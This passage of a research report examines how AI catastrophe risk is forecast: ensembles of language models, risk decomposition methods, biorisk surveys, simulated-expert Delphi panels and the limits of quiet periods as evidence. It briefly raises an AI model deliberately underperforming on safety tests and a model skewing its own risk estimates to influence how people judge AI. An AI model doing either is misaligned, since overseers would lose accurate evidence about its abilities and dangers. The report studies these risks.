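The four models' forecasts provide much less information than four independent forecasts if their errors are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula for correlated forecasters, three or four such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

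This method overstates how many mistakes the models share. An error here is the difference between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, so two people who give 50% for every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro's models also had no search tools, so they all lacked the same recent news.

Questions with numerical answers avoid the coin-toss problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. With that correlation, thirty answers are only as informative as 1.65 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong in the same direction. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar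 pattern in a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge. When models chose a wrong answer, they chose the same one 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

An exact formula for the squared error of an average shows why differences between forecasters are useful. If *n* forecasters give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ with mean *p̄*, and the outcome is *y*, then

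$$(\bar p-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2 .$$

The last term is the spread of the forecasts. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 40% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The spread is 0.04, so their mean forecast of 60% scores 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If both had said 60%, the spread would be zero and averaging would not improve the score.

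*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions, so the order of these drops is more reliable than their exact sizes.

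AIRO chooses its models for general ability rather than for differences in their forecasts, and at launch they came from only two companies. Adding models from other developers might help, but perhaps not much, because in the test of rough estimates, models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. Adding weak forecasters for the sake of variety can also make the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best forecasting bots nearly matched Metaculus's professional forecasters, trailing by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

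All the models may also err in the same direction. The average forecasts of Spiro's models were 7 to 14 percentage points higher than the share of questions that resolved yes. Newer models with search may not have this bias, and AIRO's estimate of 0.01% for the first year shows that its models don't add several points to every forecast. But a milder tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events could still raise the median.

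### Estimates borrowed from people

Models can reproduce human estimates of AI risk without any new analysis. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with no deadline. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%.

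The models had no web access, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and are plausibly an average of what people have written, shaped by further training. That would explain why the answers cluster near the middle of a very wide range of human opinion. Newer models' answers cluster more tightly, perhaps because those models learned from more of the same published estimates.

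AIRO's models can also find estimates online. The day before the launch forecasts, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic over researchers' estimates of 10%, 20% and more. These numbers were easy to find, but the article doesn't show that the models used them. The models list their main sources, so readers can check those for estimates the models may have copied, but a model cites nothing when it repeats a figure it learned in training.

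Seeing other people's forecasts can make an AI system more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* reports that on 76 prediction-market questions, seeing the market price improved the system's Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075, while the price alone scored 0.096. But unlike market prices, which have a good record, estimates of AI catastrophe have no record. Using human forecasts as an input also makes the AI's forecast harder to combine with them. If AIRO's 6% partly reflects the expert panel's 2%, a government that averages the two estimates counts the panel twice.

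Bridgewater's researchers blocked their system from the main prediction-market sites to test it without market prices. The institute could similarly run AIRO with published estimates of AI risk blocked. A large change in the forecast would show that the models rely on those estimates. If the forecast stayed the same, the models might still be using estimates from their training data, and a developer would have to train a model without them to rule that out.

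Experts adopting AI forecasts would also be a problem, because their own forecasts would no longer provide a separate check on the AI systems. Spiro looked for this among Metaculus users after ChatGPT's release and found no clear sign of it. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it covered a period when AI forecasts were much less accurate than those of the site's users.

### The effects of prompts and training

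A single answer from a model is a noisy measurement. In Kauk's data, 54% of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest came from variation between runs. Averaging five runs raised the first share to 85%. The test used only one prompt, so it can't measure how much the wording matters.

Repeated runs do not average out the effect of a prompt. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, some models received different versions of the prompt in different runs. Answers within the same run tended to err in the same direction, and in six models these differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the error variance. That share is small, but the prompt may matter more for questions about catastrophe, which give a model much less to base its answer on than the study's questions, which had correct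 answers.

Examples published by the AI company Opper show how easily a model can produce a precise-looking estimate. One model, told to reason from first principles without outside figures, multiplied 0.65, 0.45 and 0.92 to get a 27% risk of catastrophe. Grok 4 started from a 65% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 40% chance that it would have the wrong goals, and arrived at 12%, which implies a remaining factor of about 46%. In another example, a model answered a similar question with a central estimate of 18%. These are single answers from different models, so they do not isolate the effect of the prompt. But they show that excluding published estimates is not enough to make a forecast well founded, because a model may invent the inputs instead.

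Training may also affect a model's forecasts of AI risk, for example if the developer trained it to sound cautious or reassuring on the subject. The evidence for this is indirect. Kauk found that models from Chinese developers gave odds of catastrophe 1.25 times those given by comparable US models, which is like the difference between probabilities of 10% and 12%. The difference could come from training data or from the developers' deliberate choices. Comparing a model's forecasts before and after its final stages of training would be more informative, but usually only the developer can do that.

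### When the ensemble changes

Under AIRO's membership rule, the forecasters change whenever a new model enters the top four, so the headline figure can move even if nothing in the world has changed. If a new model that gave 1.5% for 2050 had replaced GPT-6 Astra at launch, the median would have fallen from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%, depending on the exact forecasts of the middle two models.

Replacing models might also push the figure in one direction over time. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (fragments of text) to 13.2% for those at $16. Newer models did not give higher estimates once he accounted for price and other characteristics, so a steady rise is not certain. If more capable models give higher estimates, those estimates may be more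 accurate, or they may only reflect different parts of what people have written.

The problem is especially awkward for AIRO because a model that sets a new record on the ECI may make a catastrophe more likely and also joins the ensemble that estimates that risk. The institute could separate the two effects by keeping the old ensemble running for a few weeks after each change. If the old models raised their forecasts after reading about the new one, that would suggest a response to news, but if only the new ensemble's forecast moved, the cause would be the change in membership.

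## How risk models break a catastrophe into steps

A risk modeler lists the events that would have to occur for a catastrophe to happen, estimates how likely each one is and calculates the total. This shows how the catastrophe could happen and which part of the forecast is weakest, which a single figure such as AIRO's 6% doesn't. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the approach to a 1975 study of US nuclear power plants, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A reactor has a known set of parts that can break, but an AI system can do many things that nobody has listed, for many kinds of users, so modelers have to decide which dangers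 to include before estimating anything.

### The scenario method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted this approach to AI at the research organization SaferAI. For misuse of AI, they multiply four factors:

$$\text{expected yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success} .$$

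Suppose ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the expected damage becomes 1.2⁴ times as large, or about $207 million. Several modest effects can therefore more than double the risk, and developers could miss this combined increase if they test one AI capability at a time.

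The method has six steps. The researchers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Cyberattacks alone give 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic, that have often happened before or that AI is likely to change. They then break each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into stages. More stages make each estimate easier, but they leave out routes that an expert answering a broader question might consider.

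In the third step, the researchers estimate a baseline, the risk without AI, from past incidents and case studies, and a specialist reviews the estimate. To test this review, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past incidents.

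The last three steps add AI. The researchers choose a benchmark for each factor and pick about five of its tasks, from easy to hard. They ask experts what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The answers form a curve from benchmark performance to risk, so the researchers can estimate the risk from a new model without asking the experts again.

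A computer fits a probability distribution to each answer and then simulates the total many times. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps related opinions together. For example, an expert who thinks AI will help attackers find victims may also think it will help them break in.

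### How errors compound

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes the overall probability sensitive to small errors in each one. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 50% chance, the overall probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Raising each estimate by a fifth, to 60%, raises the overall probability to about 8%, which is about 2.5 times as high.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, independently of the others, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2^√5, or 1.5. But an expert who overestimates AI in general will probably overestimate it at every step, so those errors will compound instead of canceling.

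Dependence between the steps can matter even more. The correct formula for five steps is

$$P(\text{all five}) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\,P(s_3 \mid s_1,s_2)\cdots P(s_5 \mid s_1,\dots,s_4) ,$$

where each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose each step has a 50% chance but they always succeed or fail together. Once the first step succeeds, the others are certain, so the total is 50%. An expert who considered each step in isolation would answer 50% five times and get 3%, sixteen times too low.

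Real cases usually fall between these extremes. In a simple example, half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all five is (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2, or about 30%. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts to assume that the preceding step succeeded. Their simulation still leaves out some connections, such as the possibility that more people may try an attack if AI makes it more likely to succeed.

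### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such connections. Each variable is a node, and arrows run to it from the variables that directly influence it. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of those variables' values. In the example above, the attacker's skill would be a node with arrows to all five steps. The network would give the correct overall probability of 30%, and we could also update it with evidence. If an attacker succeeds at the first step, the probability that they are skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and their chance of succeeding at the second step rises from 50% to 82%.

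SaferAI's researchers also write their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but simple ones that mostly follow a single attack from start to finish. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* contrasts these with a network proposed by Jackson and colleagues in 2026, which covers the wider system, including defenses. The output of that network is the probability that AI-enabled cyber threats cross a limit that would trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI's method is more useful for finding the stage of an attack where better defenses would help most.

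The wider network needs many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems* doubted that adding detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor. If experts have to guess most of the probabilities, a detailed network may only look more precise.

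### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the scenario method to nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. It measures AI's abilities with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

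The human panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. A full set of answers was 50 estimates per person in each of two rounds, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from simulated experts, which were five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to answer as a different kind of specialist. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

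In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. The expected damage from phishing rose the most. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, and no single factor explained the increase in every scenario.

The expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also found a statistical reason. For quantities without a natural upper limit, they use a distribution with the mean

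$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6} ,$$

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the ends of the distribution. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 1 and runs from 0.4 to 10, so its mean is 2.4. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to 1.1 because of AI, but gives a distribution from 0.5 to 2. The mean falls to 1.15. The model now shows that AI halves the quantity, although the expert thought it would slightly increase it. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

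Both people and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

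Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The results for seven scenarios depend mostly on one AI model's estimates, and in the only case with a human comparison, that model estimated a lower risk than the specialists did. All nine risk models also estimate yearly economic damage, so none gives a probability of global catastrophe.

### From AI capabilities to epidemics

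Forecasters can also skip most of the steps and estimate directly how an AI capability would change the risk of harm. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That threshold is about one eight-thousandth of the deaths in a global catastrophe. Participants then estimated the probability again for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming that tests in early 2026 had found them.

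| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers on AI capabilities were similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two sets of safeguards. AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% estimate applies only if the measures are in place, and it doesn't account for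 how likely governments and companies are to adopt them.

Fifty-seven virologists helped write the troubleshooting test, which has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The median participant expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. When the researchers gave the test to teams of virologists for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, at least five years earlier than forecast. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats, although most experts had expected the listed capabilities between 2030 and 2040.

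Taken literally, the conditional forecast implies that the risk for 2028 is now about 1.5%, but later forecasters put it much lower. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists after AI had passed the virology threshold. The respondents' median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage. These were different people, so they may have been less worried from the start. The experts in the first study may also have imagined that an AI able to match top virologists so soon would be powerful in other ways too.

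The second survey accompanied a test of the next step, whether AI models that give good answers also help novices do good laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for the outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

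The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may tell us little about newer ones. Forecasters also considered a repeat in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. In that case, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate at one step would thus roughly double the final risk, since the other obstacles would remain.

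*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a simple risk model that combines historical cases with expert estimates to calculate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The chance rose from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI both gave many more science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and helped them plan. This result is similar in size to the first survey's, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Righetti also worked on that survey.

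### Scalable Delphi

A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and a large risk model may need hundreds of estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether AI models could fill every role in such a study. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.

In this method, one AI model plays five experts with different backgrounds. For cybersecurity, these include a defense specialist, a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert reads the same evidence and independently gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. The model also plays a mediator, who summarizes the spread of answers and the main arguments without naming anyone or recommending a value. The experts then revise their estimates, and the panel's answer is usually the mean or median of the final round. The experiments in the paper cost about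 $530.

Nobody can observe the true probability that a hypothetical attack succeeds, so the researchers first tested the method on known numbers. They took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the five experts to estimate it from the others. The experts answered in one round without a mediator, so the test did not check whether discussion helps. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining scores.

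The highest correlations can overstate the panels' skill. BountyBench has three kinds of tasks, and agents did badly at detecting flaws (0% to 12.5%) but much better at fixing them (25% to 90%). Using only the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79, so a forecaster can score well without knowing much about the agents. The panels reached 0.95 to 0.97 overall, but their average correlation within a single kind of task was only 0.71.

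When the researchers also removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on the other two benchmarks fell below zero. Guessing near the average produces a negative correlation automatically, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. Most of the accuracy came back when the panels saw the agents' names, so they were using knowledge about those systems. They were not just recalling published scores, since the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to state the Cybench scores from memory.

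The plausible ranges were much less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The experts did not have to aim for a particular percentage, so there is no exact target for comparison. But a risk model that draws its simulated values from such ranges will understate the uncertainty in its total.

### Comparisons with human panels

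Lorenz and Fritz then ran the full method, with a mediator and two rounds, on three studies that human experts had already completed. The first was a March 2025 SaferAI study of the probability that attackers with AI would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6. GPT-5.1's close match with one panel is weak evidence of accuracy, because the two panels disagreed considerably on the same questions.

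The second study examined SaferAI's ransomware scenario. The AI panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for quantities. The table shows the medians for the most capable hypothetical AI. The last row was calculated by multiplication.

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
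| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The product of just two factors differs almost nineteenfold between the AI panels. The panels' written reasons did not explain the difference. Both mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but assigned them very different numbers.

Another gap between the human and simulated experts in this study came from an ambiguous question. The experts had to estimate the average ransom, and their information sheet gave a baseline payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts took the question to mean the average payment when a victim does pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each AI panel instead started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000), which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim doesn't pay. After the researchers clarified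 the wording, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

The Delphi discussion made this error worse. Only one expert in the Claude panel started from the intended figure, estimating $575,000. That expert cut the estimate to $275,000 after the mediator's summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its answer and correctly guessed that the others were factoring in the chance of payment. The misreading may explain part of SaferAI's earlier finding that simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% below human ones, since $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000. Nobody has confirmed this, and the match could be a coincidence.

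The third study, by Bamber and colleagues in 2019, estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, both AI panels gave a median of about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human figure of 120. For 2300, the two AI panels' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. In all three studies, the panels agreed most near known baselines and least on distant or extreme cases, which make up almost all of catastrophic risk.

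Agreement among the simulated experts also means little. In the ransomware study, experts run on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after reading the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same expert role still differed by 4.4 points between models. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty.

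### Why benchmark scores are easier to predict than harm

A panel estimating a hidden benchmark score can look at similar systems' scores on the same test, but no similar results exist for an AI catastrophe. Even with those scores, the panel's largest errors on CyberGym, the third benchmark, came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see.

A benchmark tests an AI system on a fixed set of tasks, but harm also depends on who wants to cause it, what else they need, and how defenders respond. By mid-2025, AI could match top virologists on written questions, yet it gave novices no measurable help in Active Site's laboratory. A forecaster who predicted both results correctly would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how well governments would contain an outbreak.

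Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on benchmarks as a minimum requirement. Failing would be a good reason to reject a panel's risk estimates, but the estimates could still be wrong if the panel passes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds a concern about circularity, because the simulated experts are AI systems estimating the dangers of AI. A more capable model might recognize that its answers will affect how people judge AI risk and skew them, which scores on past benchmarks would not reveal.

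### What the models leave out and what the law requires

*Open Problems*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that a set of scenarios can cover only part of the danger. Many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough to compare two defenses, but a regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe to release needs an upper bound. SaferAI's method can also underestimate risk because its experts give ranges for average values, so the simulation tends to miss rare, extremely large losses. Murray and colleagues advise modeling these losses separately.

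A single mistake can also affect every scenario. If an AI model deliberately performs badly on a safety test, or testers miss some of what it can do, all the estimates based on that test will be too low. The baselines will also become less reliable, because attackers increasingly use AI and data on attacks without it will become scarce. Defenders change their methods too, so a model of one typical attack can go out of date within months. The workshop's participants generally preferred to update risk models when important evidence arrives, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

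Without past catastrophes to check against, modelers can test only parts of a model. They can run trials on single steps, as Active Site did, or vary each input to see which ones change the result most. They can also build several models with different structures and compare the results. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the same defense first, which may be all a government needs to choose where to spend money.

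Legislators have acted before these problems are solved. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risk. According to *Open Problems*, the law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The financial threshold for LEAP's smaller harm event is 100 times higher.

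California's definition specifies how large a harm must be, but not how probable it may be before a developer has to act. Aviation rules do set such a limit, and Murray and colleagues cite the US requirement that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. An AI developer could in principle calculate a comparable figure, but it largely chooses its own method, and another developer using different scenarios could get a very different figure for the same danger.

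## Why the absence of a catastrophe says little about whose forecast was right

An aviation regulator can eventually check a claimed failure rate because aircraft fly many hours every year. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe this way. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence for the forecasters who considered it very unlikely, because forecasters who gave it ten times the probability also thought it probably wouldn't happen.

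### How little a quiet period proves

Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI within five years, which is about what LEAP's experts said for 2030. Another gives 3%. Five years pass and nothing happens. The standard measure of what this shows is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome according to one forecaster divided by its probability according to the other:

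$$\frac{1-0.003}{1-0.03} = \frac{0.997}{0.97} \approx 1.03 .$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 would favor neither forecaster. Someone who initially thought the two forecasters were equally likely to be right should now favor the less worried one by 50.7% to 49.3%. The less worried forecaster has a Brier score of 0.000009 and the other has a score of 0.0009, a difference of less than 0.001.

Ratios from independent periods multiply, so evidence of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower forecast would take

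$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.997/0.97)} \approx 109$$

quiet periods, or 545 years. The periods would also have to be alike, and AI in 2060 will hardly resemble AI in 2026. A catastrophe in the first five years, on the other hand, would immediately favor the higher forecast by 10 to 1. Almost all the evidence that could separate the two forecasters would come from an event that both consider very unlikely.

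Quiet periods are more informative about extreme forecasts. The table compares several higher forecasts with the 0.3% forecast.

| Higher forecast for five years | Likelihood ratio after one quiet period | Quiet periods needed for 20-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.007 | 425 |
| 3% | 1.03 | 109 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 29 |
| 50% | 1.99 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 19.9 | 1 |

Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, recalls that Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Ehrlich was confident and gave a date, so a single decade could refute him. Few forecasts of AI catastrophe are that easy to refute. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people worried about AI should reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. The lack of a catastrophe by then would be a reasonable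 basis for reconsidering if someone had given it a 50% probability, but almost no reason to change if they had said 3%. Slow progress in AI would be a better reason, and Valentine's proposal covers that too.

### What zero events can rule out

Medical researchers have a similar problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a serious side effect. If each of *n* patients independently has a probability *r* of the side effect, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

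$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula for smaller ones. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing, and researchers want to test an additional treatment that might protect them. If seven patients take both and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%, but not that the combination is harmless.

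One five-year period without an AI catastrophe rules out only probabilities above 95%. Ten such periods, or half a century, would still be compatible with a 26% chance per period. Ruling out 3% would take about 100 periods, and ruling out 0.3% would take about 1,000, or 5,000 years. AIRO's forecast for its first year is 0.01%, and it would take some 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is no higher than that.

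For older dangers, the record is long enough to be useful. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes. They conclude that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They add that this gives no guarantee about risks our ancestors did not face.

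### Nobody left to keep score

The Brier score rewards honesty only if someone applies it whatever happens. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be there to penalize a forecaster for having said too little. For someone who believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty shrinks to

$$(1-q)\,p^2 ,$$

which is smallest when *p* is zero. A forecaster who believes in a 10% chance of extinction and cares only about the score should therefore report 0%. The organizers of the 2022 tournament reduced this problem, according to Astral Codex Ten, by also rewarding predictions of possible steps towards extinction, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange.

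Even if people survive to score the forecasts, the reward for accuracy is tiny. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% but carelessly reports 0.3% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.027², or about 0.0007. If a sponsor paid $1,000 per point, that error would cost the forecaster an average of 73 cents.

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome by scoring participants on how well they predict each other's answers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that this method has a new weakness now that the 2022 results are public. Participants in a future tournament can start from the published medians and adjust them slightly, because they expect everyone else to do the same. Their estimates would then move closer together without becoming more accurate.

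### The anthropic shadow

People can only ever find themselves in a history that they or their ancestors survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. In their simplest model, a huge volcanic eruption has a probability *P* of happening in a given period, and humans survive it with probability *Q*. Among the possible histories that still contain humans, the share with an eruption is

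$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ} .$$

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 1/11, about 9%. Survivors who used their own history to estimate the danger would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record deserves no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow and apply the idea mainly to natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

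Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is itself evidence. Suppose a geologist doesn't know whether the chance of an eruption is 50% or 9% per period. She knows that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and she finds one eruption in the past 11 periods.

- Life had a 0.14% chance of lasting 11 periods at the higher rate and a 39% chance at the lower one. Her existence therefore favors the lower rate by 281 to 1.
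- Among planets where life did last, exactly one past eruption is a common finding at the higher rate (39%) and a less common one at the lower rate (10%). The geological record therefore favors the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.

Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. The geologist would get the same answer by treating the eruptions as coin tosses and ignoring survival. Thomas thinks people who worry about the shadow look only at the second piece of evidence. To support this, he imagines an observer watching the Earth safely from Mars. She has the same facts as the geologist, and it is hard to see why she should reach a different conclusion.

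Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on a contested view of when people should match their confidence to known chances. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* considers whether the shadow biases its estimates and finds that the effect is usually small. In its simplest model, the bias changes the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates were very high, most species that survived long enough to study their own past would be those that developed unusually fast, so they would see a shorter history than our 200,000 years. The bias becomes severe only if intelligence always takes about the same long time to develop.

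The dispute has little effect on forecasts of AI risk because the record is short. Suppose the two forecasters' 0.3% and 3% had been probabilities of extinction. If the shadow is real, five years without extinction don't favor either forecast, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. If Thomas is right, the ratio is 1.03. The shadow hardly matters for a catastrophe that most people would survive.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

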